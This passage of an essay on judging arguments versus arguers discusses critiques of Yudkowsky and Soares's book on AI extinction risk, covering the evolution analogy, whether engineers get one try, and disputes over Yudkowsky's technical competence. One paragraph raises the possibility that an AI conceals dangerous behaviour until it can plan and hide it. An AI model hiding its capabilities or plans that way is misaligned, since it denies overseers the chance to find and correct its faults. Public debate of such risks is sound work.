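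Ngo and Shah are each right about a different kind of listener. A researcher looking for neglected problems should want original ideas, even from someone who is often wrong. A funder choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics needs reliable estimates, and Yudkowsky's record gives her little reason to adopt his.

### Attacking the book or the author

When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, some critics questioned Yudkowsky's competence, while others, including Barnett and colleagues, criticized the book's argument. The book compares training an AI with evolution, which shaped people to have children but produced people who use contraception and love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which hold none of what it learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in a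 neural network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

They also reject the claim that engineers will get only one try at making a superhuman AI safe. They expect many systems to fall between an AI that can't resist control and one that can't be stopped, and they think engineers can find and correct the faults in those systems. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world.

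Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the answer because they run a company that develops AI. But a reader can check what genes do in a biology textbook, and can consider whether intermediate systems would reveal the faults of later ones. One reply to their essay was that some dangerous behaviour may appear only once an AI is capable enough to plan and hide it. Anyone can consider that argument too, and evidence from trained models would help settle it.

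Other critics said that Yudkowsky doesn't understand deep learning well enough to deserve a hearing. A defender answered that respected experts disagree about him, that many consider him worth listening to, and that Hinton doesn't dismiss him for lacking technical expertise. A critic replied that Hinton shared Yudkowsky's general concern but hadn't vouched for his technical knowledge, and asked for the name of any prominent deep-learning expert who had. Both can be right, and a reader still wouldn't know whether the comparison with evolution is sound.

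Critics who attack someone's technical competence can also get the technology wrong themselves. One reviewer complained that the book never explains how AI works, then described language models as counting which words appear near each other and following a program that people wrote. But nobody wrote the rules that a trained model follows. A reader who trusted whoever sounded more technical could easily have sided with the reviewer.

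Yudkowsky's competence matters when he asks people to take something on trust. If he says that no known training method can give an AI reliably good goals, a reader who can't check this has to ask how well he knows the methods. His competence matters even more to somebody deciding whether to donate to MIRI, because she would be paying partly for judgements he hasn't made yet, which she can't check.
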